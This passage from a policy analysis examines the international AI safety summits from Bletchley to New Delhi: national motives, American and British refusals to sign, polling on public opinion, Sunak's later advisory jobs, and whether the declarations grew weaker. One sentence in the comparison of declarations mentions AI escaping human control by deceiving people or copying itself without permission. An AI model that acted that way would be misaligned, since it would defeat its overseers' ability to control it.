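Attending may also have affected policy in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found that including senior Chinese AI figures in international forums such as Bletchley helped to make safety a legitimate policy priority there. It also credits a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In February 2025 China announced its own counterpart to the Western safety institutes. China's leaders have repeatedly praised Bletchley, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024). This praise commits China to little and reminds other governments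 that it has taken part from the start.

### Vance's speech and the American refusal

When the Paris summit opened, the Trump administration had been in office for three weeks. It had already ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and begun to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. The summit's declaration had "Inclusive and Sustainable" in its title. According to CSIS, Washington reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Most governments could sign without political difficulty at home, but the Trump administration would have had to explain its signature to its supporters.

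Vance began his first foreign address as vice-president by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that the United States would keep its lead in AI and would work with other countries on its own terms, though not with authoritarian regimes that used AI for censorship and propaganda. He also said that the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, pushed American companies towards censorship, and that the EU's data protection law burdened small firms so heavily that it discouraged them from selling in Europe.

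Much of Vance's speech would have appealed to Americans. Republicans had complained for years that social media companies suppressed conservative opinions in the name of fighting what Vance called "so-called misinformation". Technology companies heard that the government would oppose foreign rules that cost them money, and several of their heads had attended Trump's inauguration. Vance also promised a "pro-worker" approach to AI, which addressed voters who feared for their jobs. His intended audience can only be inferred from the speech, but European officials had little reason to care about American workers.

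Vance left before von der Leyen spoke, though her speech was also about investment and optimism. His departure made the disagreement look wider than the two speeches did. Refusing to sign also hurt the United States diplomatically, because China signed and could appear more cooperative, though Vance's domestic audience was unlikely to mind.

### Why Britain refused too

Britain's refusal was harder to understand because the country had started the summit series. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The rival explanation is that Keir Starmer's government wanted to stay close to Washington.

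The declaration's text partly supports the official explanation. CSIS found few concrete actions in it, and supporters of stronger safety rules made similar complaints. The British government also soon gave security more prominence, at least in name. On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. However, a government that finds a text too weak can sign it and say what is missing, and the British government never explained why refusing was better.

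The case for the rival explanation is mostly circumstantial. Starmer was trying to avoid American tariffs and was due to visit Trump two weeks later. Britain also has little leverage. Ritchie and colleagues observe that it lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. Britain's institute depended on American companies voluntarily giving it access to their models. An unnamed Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had little strategic choice but to be "downstream of the US". Starmer's spokesperson, however, said they were not aware of the American position.

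A year after refusing to sign in Paris, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains only a short passage on security and proposes no system of global governance. This weakens Britain's official explanation for the earlier refusal, since such omissions should have led it to refuse again. One obvious difference was that the United States had now signed. Britain may also have wanted to please India or avoid another round of criticism, so the change doesn't settle why it refused in Paris.

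The institute's new name suited both London and Washington. In Britain, "security" suggested protection from criminals and hostile states, which voters easily understand. In Washington, "safety" had become associated with the Biden administration and with efforts to police speech. The British government said that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, subjects on which it might have clashed with Vance. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and it had already been studying cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. During the Paris summit, CSIS heard rumours that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name too, which it did that June.

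### Burnham's position since July 2026

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that he abolished the technology department Sunak had created and moved the AI Security Institute into a new department serving the prime minister. Ball warns that Burnham spread the rest of AI policy so widely that nobody may be in charge of it.

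Burnham soon had the chance to sign a more demanding text. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI, which 22 leaders endorsed. The call proposed mandatory testing before companies release a model, and asked UN members to consider an institution to set standards and verify compliance, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It dealt with governance and security much more directly than the Paris statement had, but Britain was still not among the first signatories, and neither were the United States, China or France.

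The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that Burnham told the UN that week that Britain could be an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global standards. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* describes the two men as on a "collision course", although Burnham also called Britain "America's closest ally".

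On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement on four principles. Humans must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and the technology must serve the public. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he wants the G20 to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and linked the subject to a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry. In the announcement he asks AI companies to be transparent but does not propose a law requiring it.

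Staying off the Nordic list avoided a dispute with Washington, but Burnham may also have wanted to claim credit for an agreement. He can do that as host of a G20 summit in Manchester, where he used to be mayor, but as the twenty-third signatory to another government's text he could only have taken a position. Others already want a share of the credit. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) published the prime minister's answers to MPs and noted that his own committee had set out many of the same principles a fortnight before.

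### Why Washington and Beijing both signed in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, the American delegate in New Delhi, rejected centralised oversight of AI, but his government still endorsed the declaration. The two positions were compatible because the text creates no oversight. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsers promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty" and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The drafters also left out most of the terms Washington had disliked in Paris.

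Kratsios also promoted a programme for exporting American AI systems and told delegates that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", Nolan reports. Endorsing the text allowed Washington to promote these exports without offending the host.

China could support the declaration just as easily. Its passages on open-source AI, wider access and national sovereignty resemble what Chinese leaders say, and refusing would have let India speak for developing countries unopposed. But Beijing has put more effort into its own organisation. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote speech at a Shanghai conference where 29 founding signatories launched WAICO, an AI body aimed at the Global South, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). No major Western democracy joined. China will get more credit from an organisation based in Shanghai than from being one of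 many signatories to India's declaration.

India and the United States made their most substantial agreement that week outside the declaration. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals, which already included Britain, Japan, South Korea and Israel. According to *The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, Pax Silica aims to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. The United States gained a very large partner for that effort. It also got India to pledge "pro-innovation" regulation in a bilateral AI partnership, a commitment closer to American preferences than anything in the summit declarations.

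By joining, India gained recognition as a country that could contribute to the supply chain as well as buy from it. It also repaired relations with Washington after a dispute over its purchases of Russian oil. The Asia Group regards the move as hedging, because India kept separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia. The declaration came out a day after India joined, and the United States was among its endorsers. Nobody has shown that the two decisions were part of a deal, though it would have been awkward for the United States to refuse to endorse the declaration just after welcoming India as a partner.

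Trump has since become more hostile to international rules. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he told the UN in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. A week later he signed an accord with six American technology companies. It is voluntary, like summit declarations, but it let him announce safeguards at home without another government's consent.

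### Kenya, Rwanda and Singapore

Kenya, Rwanda and Singapore endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations. Their signatures attract little attention abroad, and there is little public evidence of how the three governments explained them at home. The governments' clearest domestic messages are about their own projects.

Singapore uses the summits to show technical competence. Its leader joined the small second-day session at Bletchley by video, according to the White House press pool (2023), and a small state values being included in such a group. During the Paris summit, Singapore's digital ministry announced its own pilot scheme for testing AI applications and a joint report with Japan on tests the two countries had carried out together.

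In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, where African governments produced their own declaration. Hosting gave President Paul Kagame grounds to present Rwanda to its citizens as the country that had brought the continent together on AI, which he could not have claimed by signing a declaration in Paris.

Kenya and Singapore joined the Nordic call in September 2026. *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao, named Singapore first among the signatories and noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. This coverage shows how a signature can reach readers at home as national news, though the emphasis was the newspaper's choice and not a government message. Seven months earlier, both governments had endorsed India's text, which praises voluntary measures. In the Nordic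 call they asked for binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). They could endorse both texts because neither is binding.

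## Whether voters and foreign audiences were impressed

A government gets credit for a summit only if its audience notices the event, likes it and thinks the government was responsible. Speeches and press releases show what leaders hoped for, but the evidence on whether they succeeded comes from polls, research on similar events and what companies and other governments did next.

### What British people thought in autumn 2023

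Several polling companies asked about AI in the weeks before the Bletchley summit. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) used a panel for which every household in the country had a known chance of selection. Deltapoll surveyed nine countries for the British government, which published the results as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. YouGov (2023) asked its question on the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech. Savanta's poll appeared in PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit*.

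| Pollster | Dates in 2023 | British sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 14–20 September | 5,098 | Is the UK government doing too much, too little or the right amount to regulate AI? | 60% too little, 13% the right amount, 3% too much |
| Deltapoll | 9–13 October | 1,090 | Would you support a government-backed institute that tests whether powerful AI is safe? | 62% yes |
| YouGov | 26 October | 2,805 | How much confidence do you have in current and future UK governments to regulate AI effectively? | 14% confident |
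| Savanta | Published in the week of the summit | 2,060 | Is it important for the UK to host the summit? | 76% yes, 15% no |

The questions in the table are paraphrases, and PoliticsHome did not publish Savanta's exact wording. Of the four, only Savanta's question mentions the summit, and it got the most favorable answer. But it is easy to agree that your country should host an important meeting. In the same survey, 51 percent did not trust the government to develop policies against the risks of AI, and 38 percent did. Since 76 percent thought that hosting was important, at least 27 percent of respondents must have thought so while distrusting the government on AI policy.

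Most of Savanta's respondents supported inviting China, Sunak's most disputed decision, which hawks in his party opposed. About 73 percent thought it important that China attend, almost as many as said the same of the United States, and only 14 percent disagreed.

YouGov's question was about "current and future" governments, so the low figure reflects general doubt about politicians rather than a verdict on Sunak. Conservative voters were barely more confident than Labour voters, at 17 percent and 13 percent, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. The article also reports that answers to all the survey's questions had hardly changed since May. The government had announced the summit in June and promoted it ever since, so nearly five months of publicity had made no visible difference to public opinion of AI.

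The public also wanted more regulation than Sunak was offering. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports a YouGov poll in which 78 percent supported a global AI watchdog. ControlAI commissioned the poll and campaigns for strict rules, but Ipsos had no such interest and its result supports the same conclusion. Sunak's new institute matched public opinion better than his refusal to rush into legislation did.

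None of these polls shows whether the summit won Sunak any votes. To find out, a pollster would have had to ask the same people about him before and after the summit, or compare people who followed it with similar people who did not.

### Sunak's ratings and the election

Sunak's personal ratings are a cruder test, because other news affected them too. YouGov subtracts the percentage of people with an unfavourable view of a politician from the percentage with a favourable one. Sunak's score was −41 at the end of August 2023, according to PinkNews' *Rishi Sunak’s approval rating hits all-time low in August* (2023). YouGov's *Sunak slips to worst ever favourability rating amid government Rwanda policy rows* (2023) reports a score of −49 in mid-December, ten points lower than in late November. That implies a score of −39 in late November, about three weeks after the summit.

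An improvement of two points between August and November means very little. If each poll had about 2,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of about five points between them. For the same reason, the polls could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points. Any such gain disappeared in December, when Conservative MPs were fighting over a bill to send asylum seekers to Rwanda.

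Another pollster, Ipsos, did not cite the summit as a factor in Rishi Sunak's ratings. *Majority of Britons hold unfavourable opinion of Rishi Sunak* (2023), based on interviews with 1,066 adults from 24 to 27 November, put his net score at −28, down from −9 in January. Keiran Pedley, Ipsos's director of politics, attributed the fall to public concern about the cost of living, the health service and immigration.

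During the election campaign the following year, Sunak's net favourability fell to −56, the lowest YouGov had recorded for him (YouGov's *The prime minister's net favourability rating hits another record low*). In July 2024 the Conservatives fell to 121 seats, from 365 at the previous election. This doesn't prove that the summit won no votes, since the party might have done slightly worse without it.

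Deltapoll also interviewed 1,120 people in France and 1,142 in South Korea, seven months before the Seoul summit and sixteen months before the Paris summit. The poll did not cover India. The largest group in South Korea thought that AI had more benefits than risks, which suited Yoon's emphasis on innovation. But 56 percent of South Koreans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, the highest figure in any of the nine countries polled, so Yoon also had reason to keep safety on the agenda. In France the largest group thought that the risks were greater than the benefits. Unless French opinion changed a great deal by February 2025, Macron's optimism suited investors better than his own voters.

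### What visits and summits do for a leader's popularity

The most careful study of a comparable event is about state visits. *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, 2021) uses international Gallup polls that asked about foreign leaders and were under way when one of those leaders visited the country being polled. It compares people interviewed in the five days before the visit began with people interviewed in the five days after. Gallup had not planned its interviews around the visits, so the two groups should have differed only in what they had seen of the visitor.

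The study covers 86 visits by 15 leaders to 38 countries, with 32,456 respondents. Approval of the visiting leader rose by 2.3 percentage points on average, and disapproval fell by 1.4. The rise in approval is about two-fifths of the typical yearly change in a foreign leader's approval, and it lasted up to about 20 days. Approval rose by 3 points where the researchers found news coverage of the visitor's public events, and did not rise where they found none.

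The host's popularity did not increase significantly. Goldsmith and colleagues looked separately at unpopular hosts who received popular guests, as David Cameron did when Barack Obama came to Britain before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. These hosts had the most to gain from their guests' popularity, but their ratings did not improve either. Goldsmith and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory, but it still gives reason to doubt that a prime minister in Sunak's position could have gained much from being photographed with Kamala Harris.

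The results apply only loosely to the AI summits. The researchers left out trips on which a leader attended only a multilateral meeting, such as a G20 summit, and most guests at Bletchley Park made that kind of trip. When they also removed 30 visits that combined a multilateral meeting with separate talks, the average effect grew to about 2.7 points. They think this is because guests at a large meeting share the press coverage. An ordinary guest at an AI summit would therefore probably gain less than 2.3 points, and only among the host's citizens, who can't vote for the guest. The AI summit trip most like the visits in the study is probably Modi's to France in February 2025, when he co-chaired the summit and also held talks with Macron.

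Research on summits themselves is less exact but no more encouraging for hosts. Dobson (2011), in *The G20 Impact on Leaders' Approval Ratings*, compared polls on Japanese prime ministers before and after international summits. Some became more popular, but for many the gain was brief, their ratings fell, or approval and disapproval rose together. Such a comparison can't separate the summit's effect from that of other news that week. Dobson thought the interesting question was why leaders still believe that summits help them. Former prime minister Yasuhiro Nakasone had speculated in his memoirs about how his place in the official photographs affected his ratings.

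A successful summit had not kept an earlier British prime minister, Gordon Brown, in power. In April 2009 he hosted the G20 leaders in London, where they agreed on a $1 trillion rescue package for the world economy. In *G20 summitry beyond global governance* (2024), Dobson records that Obama called the meeting "historic" and that others mentioned Brown as a possible head of the International Monetary Fund. Brown could not turn this praise into votes, and he lost power in 2010. Sunak had less reason to expect a reward, because his summit dealt with dangers that most voters had not experienced, whereas Brown's dealt with a crisis in which voters were losing their jobs and homes.

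A leader might also benefit by discouraging rivals. Malis and Smith (2022), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, studied American diplomatic visits from 1960 to 2013 and found that a leader who met the president was substantially less likely to lose office. They argue that a president has little reason to spend time on someone who is about to fall, so domestic opponents who see the meeting conclude that the leader is secure and put off their challenge. This argument doesn't depend on voters, so it could hold even if the public paid no attention.

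Attending a summit is probably a weaker sign than a separate visit that foreign leaders expect the host to stay in office, because guests come for the subject and to meet one another. Biden did not go to Bletchley Park, and at Seoul the leaders met by video. The position of South Korea's president, Yoon, was not secure in any case, since he lost office within a year.

### Companies and other governments

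Companies and foreign officials follow AI policy closely, so a summit is more likely to impress them than the general public. But it is hard to tell what they would have done without it. In June 2023, five months before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government was already advertising decisions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir had made about British offices.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former British ministers on the jobs they could take, gave two accounts of where Sunak announced a £2.5 billion investment by Microsoft. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft places the announcement at the AI Safety Summit, but the letter's annex places it at the Global Investment Summit, a separate event for investors later that month. The annex is more likely to be right, because Microsoft did not publish its plans until the end of November. A footnote also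 traces the 58-country declaration in Paris back to Bletchley, without mentioning that Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. A well-known summit can evidently get credit for other events, even from an official body with no reason to flatter the host.

Microsoft announced a new AI centre in London in April 2024. Google DeepMind had made the city a good place to hire AI researchers, and one of DeepMind's founders, Mustafa Suleyman, had just taken charge of Microsoft's consumer AI business. These facts explain the choice of London more simply than Britain's reputation after the summit does.

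The companies' continuing work with the British government is better evidence that they took it seriously. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2025 that included joint research with the AI Security Institute, and OpenAI signed one that July. Both signed with a Labour government, so their interest did not depend on Sunak. However, both hoped to see their products used in British public services, which would have been a good reason to sign even if they had no regard for the institute.

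Other governments' willingness to host later summits suggests that their leaders expected to gain something, but it does not show that earlier hosts had benefited. The governments that followed Britain in setting up AI safety institutes gave a stronger sign that they were impressed, because doing so required staff and money.

Dobson's work on the G20 suggests why leaders might want to host even if voters don't reward them. Lee Myung-bak, South Korea's president from 2008 to 2013, could not run for a second term, but he campaigned hard to host the 2010 summit. He told South Koreans that its success would be theirs and the country's. The domestic press largely agreed, and one verdict was that South Korea had proved it could "play a central role in global diplomacy". Lee could still value that reception, both for himself and for the country.

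### Sunak's later jobs

The week after the Bletchley summit, Gill discussed speculation about Sunak's next job. He mentioned Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who had joined Facebook, but did not claim to know whether Sunak had anything similar in mind.

In October 2025, fifteen months after he left office, Sunak became a senior adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic while remaining a member of Parliament, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025). His earlier appointments, listed in ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi*, began with a speakers' agency in December 2024, followed by posts at Stanford's Hoover Institution, the University of Oxford, a charity and the bank Goldman Sachs. ACOBA closed on 12 October 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*, so its list cannot include any later appointments.

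The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) considered whether Anthropic and Microsoft might be rewarding Rishi Sunak for something he had done as prime minister. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic calls him "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit" and accepts that some of his policies could have benefited the company. But the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. He had met the company once, at the Downing Street meeting of May 2023, and may have come across it at larger events. Sunak said Anthropic approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition in November 2024. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the Anthropic job as a reward. It reached a similar view on Microsoft, noting that a competition law passed under Sunak might harm the company.

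ACOBA based its letters on what Sunak, the companies and the Cabinet Office told it, not on an independent investigation. The committee was also cautious about how the jobs would look. It barred him, for two years after he left office, from lobbying the government for either company, advising them on government contracts or starting contact with ministers and officials on their behalf. Those limits ended in July 2026, but the ban on using privileged information from his time in office has no end date.

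Both posts are part-time and paid, and Sunak said he would give the money to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. Personal income is therefore a less likely motive for taking them, although such posts also bring contacts and status. He told the committee that his background in finance and technology, not his time in office, suited him to the Anthropic job. The summit may well have made him more attractive to AI companies, but a job offer made at least a year later is no evidence that he called the summit in the hope of getting one.

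## Whether the search for credit weakened the declarations

Most voters paid little attention to the summits, but each host still had audiences to please when it led the drafting of a declaration. The claim that seeking credit weakened the declarations is most convincing when it doesn't assume that leaders were vain or insincere. Each host chose the agenda and decided what to announce as a success. It had little reason to finish work associated with the previous host, and good reason to avoid wording that a guest might refuse to endorse. Safety commitments could therefore disappear from one summit to the next even if every host cared about safety.

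*The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accuses Macron of turning a safety summit into a showcase for French companies and moving the international report on AI safety to a side event. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for him, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". The article's most serious charge is that the summit ignored the risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul to work on. Transformer, which had leaked the Paris declaration before the summit, also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The article is openly partisan, but anyone can check its claims about the declarations against the texts.

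### Comparing the texts

The table has five rows because Seoul produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. The word counts include "risks" and "risk-based" and leave out headings, annexes and lists of countries. They come from the copies published online by the UK government, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs.

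| Text | "Risk" | "Safety" | Dangers named | What governments said they would do | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 18 | 12 | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and loss of control, with "catastrophic" harm possible | Build risk-based policies and support a research network | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, leaders | 4 | 8 | None in particular | Support safety institutes and links between them | The Paris summit |
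| Seoul, ministers | 22 | 20 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Identify thresholds for severe risk and share test data | Proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris | 1 | 4 | Harm to "information integrity" | Start a UN dialogue and scientific panel; study AI's effects on jobs and energy | Other organisers' events, such as a summit in Kigali |
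| New Delhi | 0 | 0 | None | Take note of voluntary tools, principles and guides | No date |

Anda Bologa wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". She was right, and the word "safe" is missing too. She slightly misquoted the passage closest to the subject as "potential security aspects remain important". The governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", so they called for more study and named no threat.

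Length doesn't explain the difference. The Paris and New Delhi texts are about a quarter to a third shorter than the Bletchley Declaration, so at Bletchley's rate each would still have used "risk" about twelve times. But word counts are a crude measure, because governments can write "risk" often without promising anything. The leaders in Seoul used "safety" eight times without naming any danger. Governments' stated plans are better evidence, and these also became weaker after Seoul.

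The declarations grew stronger before they weakened. Six months after Bletchley, the Seoul ministers agreed to the most specific of the five texts. They described how a model might escape human control, through deception or by copying itself without permission, and accepted a role in promoting outside testing of the riskiest models. The Paris statement, nine months later, was much weaker, so any explanation has to account for both the rise and the sharp fall.

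The governments at the Paris summit did make one commitment that others can check when they reaffirmed that they would start a UN dialogue on AI and an independent scientific panel. The UN created the panel in August 2025 and had confirmed its 40 members by the time of the New Delhi summit, according to *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, an AFP report in the Oman Observer. But governments had already agreed to both the dialogue and the panel at the UN in September 2024, so the Paris summit mostly repeated an existing commitment.

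### How the search for credit could have weakened them

A host that invites more countries gains more endorsers but also faces more objections. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) shows that the smaller group that met without China on the second day at Bletchley Park went further than the full conference and reached an agreement on testing with ten companies. Britain got both texts, though, so this isn't a case of dilution. In Seoul, the ministers of 27 countries agreed to a more specific text than the leaders of ten did, so a larger group doesn't always produce a weaker text.

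The Indian government delayed publishing the New Delhi declaration by a day to gather more signatures. "We are just trying to maximize the number," the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on the day he declined to give details of the text, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. One might naturally suspect that Indian officials were giving up passages that night to gain a few more signatures.

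The search for credit did not weaken the declarations, or at least the published text shows no sign of it. A draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened, and differs from the final version only in small corrections, such as "complementarity" for "complimentarily". The draft ends with a blank list of endorsing countries, marked A, B and C. Three days later EU officials circulated the text for the European Commission to endorse, as the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) shows. The wording was therefore ready before the summit, and Vaishnaw spent the last two days adding countries to the list.

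India could still have cut demanding passages earlier. The draft of 10 February is labelled "revised", and the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that the Commission was preparing to join talks on the text in mid-January. No earlier draft seems to be public, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether India removed a passage on safety to gain signatures or never wrote one.

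The best-documented loss came from changing the agenda between hosts. The Paris statement doesn't mention the risk thresholds, although Belfield considered work on them a key next step for the series. It praises the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but only notes "the voluntary commitments launched there".

France and India, the co-chairs in Paris, had both endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, as had 19 of the other countries that endorsed the Paris text. France could have invited these governments to continue work on the thresholds in a separate group, as it did for public interest AI, without asking all 58 countries to accept them. Apparently it didn't. This is the strongest evidence for the dilution claim, although it doesn't show why France let the subject drop. The ministers had stated only an ambition, and their officials may have had no proposals ready.

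The Paris statement also left out parts of France's own agenda. Belfield reports that Bouverot had called for three initiatives: a €500 million fund for public interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization to set binding standards. The statement includes the public interest platform but neither the "1% AI" scheme nor the organisation. Founding a world organisation in Paris would have earned Macron a great deal of credit, so a wish for credit can't easily explain its absence. Other governments were probably unwilling, though no public account of the talks confirms it.

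There is no documented case of investment announcements taking officials' time away from the negotiations, though it may have happened. It is unlikely to have happened during the summits themselves, because the Paris statement was nearly final on 7 February, two days before Macron announced the €109 billion on television, and India's text was ready before any of the pledges made that week. The announcements clearly did take attention. In Paris the safety report competed with product launches for an audience, but its authors were not negotiating the declaration.

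A host may also choose vague wording to avoid the embarrassment of ending a summit without an agreement. No insider has described a host doing this at an AI summit. The nearest thing to an example is one edit to the Élysée's statement. In the draft of 7 February 2025, the governments had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other forums. The edit replaced a modest claim about the governments' own work with an acknowledgement of work done elsewhere. Nobody has explained the change, and the sentence was hardly important enough to determine whether the summit produced an agreement.

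If France did keep the text vague to secure agreement, the tactic failed with the United States and Britain. Britain gave the lack of clarity as a reason for refusing to sign. *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the statement's weakness "led countries not to sign". That may be true of Britain, if its official explanation was sincere, but it doesn't fit the United States, whose vice-president had come to Paris to complain about too much regulation.

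### Critics and defenders of the broader texts

Critics of the Paris statement agreed that it was weak but disagreed about what it lacked. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report, said the summit had missed an opportunity to make leaders take major risks seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, told Davies that the text neglected unequal access to computing and harms already visible to researchers. One contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* most regretted that governments had not addressed global inequality.

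These complaints use different standards, so they lead to different conclusions about whether the declarations were diluted. By Bengio's standard, the series declined after Bletchley, except for the ministers' text in Seoul. By the standard of global inequality, the Paris and New Delhi summits at least moved towards the right subject.

Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, told Davies that words like "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing unless governments share an understanding of them, which she doubted. On fundamental rights, she said, the signatories had "just committed to talking more". She blamed the number of countries involved, since a large group looking for its smallest common denominator often ends up with platitudes. Her criticism restates Underdal's law, and it applies whatever the subject of a declaration and requires no assumption about Macron's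 motives.

After the New Delhi summit, the complaint was that governments had left out risks they were worried about. Mark Brakel remarked that risks discussed in the corridors had not reached the official outcome. Nolan quoted him in connection with the companies' commitments, but the remark is just as true of the declaration, which doesn't mention child safety, national security or loss of control over AI. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public. Brakel's account suggests that interest in these risks had not faded. But private conversations include researchers and campaigners as well as officials, and an official who worries about a risk may have no authority to put it in a declaration.

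Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four summits and defends the broader agenda. In the podcast interview *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), his host asked him whether the Paris summit had diluted the safety agenda. He replied that it had taken "a predictable and reasonable direction". He recalled that people in New Delhi were talking about crop yields, public services and their families' jobs. According to the episode's summary, he doesn't consider this dilution, because most of the world would take part in an agenda on AI safety only if it also covered such questions. He holds this view even though he thinks governments still don't take loss of control seriously enough.

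This reply has considerable merit. Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate, and a summit that discussed only frontier risks would give them little to do. Velasco and colleagues, who wanted the summits to stay focused on advanced AI, accepted that an agenda limited to safety might seem too negative and that adding opportunities could attract more participants. Broader texts also contained some new substance. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run AlgorithmWatch, credited the Paris summit with putting AI's own sustainability on the international agenda (Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*). Galissaire, who was otherwise scathing, looked forward to the observatory on AI's energy use that governments at the Paris summit had welcomed.

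However, a change of subject doesn't explain why the commitments became softer. If access to AI is as important as safety, governments could have promised something definite about access, such as a quantity of computing time or a date for sharing data. The New Delhi declaration contains no such promise, so someone who cared only about access would find it as weak as Bengio found the Paris text on risk. Governments also didn't have to drop safety to broaden the agenda. The Bletchley Declaration had already warned of catastrophic harm and, a few lines later, discussed helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

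Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, offered a different defence, telling Axios that the right people were having the right conversations in Paris even if the official actions brought no tangible progress. She may well be right, but she was defending the meeting and conceding the criticism of the declaration.

### Other explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, which came after the firmest declaration and before the weaker ones. His administration quickly rescinded Biden-era safety initiatives, which it described as obstacles to innovation. The New Delhi text avoids the vocabulary his officials disliked and stresses voluntary measures. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers from the American endorsement that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing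 formal global governance. A host who wanted that endorsement probably had little room to seek stronger commitments.

Trump's return is a weaker explanation for the Paris text. France had chosen the word "action" and a broader agenda in the spring of 2024, while Biden was president and the Seoul ministers were still discussing thresholds. The United States also refused to sign the Paris statement, so any passage that France cut to please Washington failed to win its signature.

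Even in New Delhi, the American explanation doesn't fully replace the one about credit. A host concerned only with safety might also have wanted Washington's endorsement, even in return for large concessions, since most of the leading AI companies are American. But an endorsement helps safety only if the declaration calls for some action or keeps a negotiation going. The New Delhi declaration calls for almost no action and sets no date for further talks. India's main immediate gain from the American signature was being able to announce it, though keeping Washington in the summit series may prove useful later.

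Commercial competition also grew between the summits. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, cheaply trained model in January 2025, weeks before the Paris summit, and governments feared being left behind. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives and political leaders talk about the technology, attributes the shift from safety to action to technological, commercial and political forces, and notes that the Seoul summit had already added innovation to the agenda. Cuéllar noticed similar pressure in Paris, where the French wanted to show that Europe could do more than regulate.

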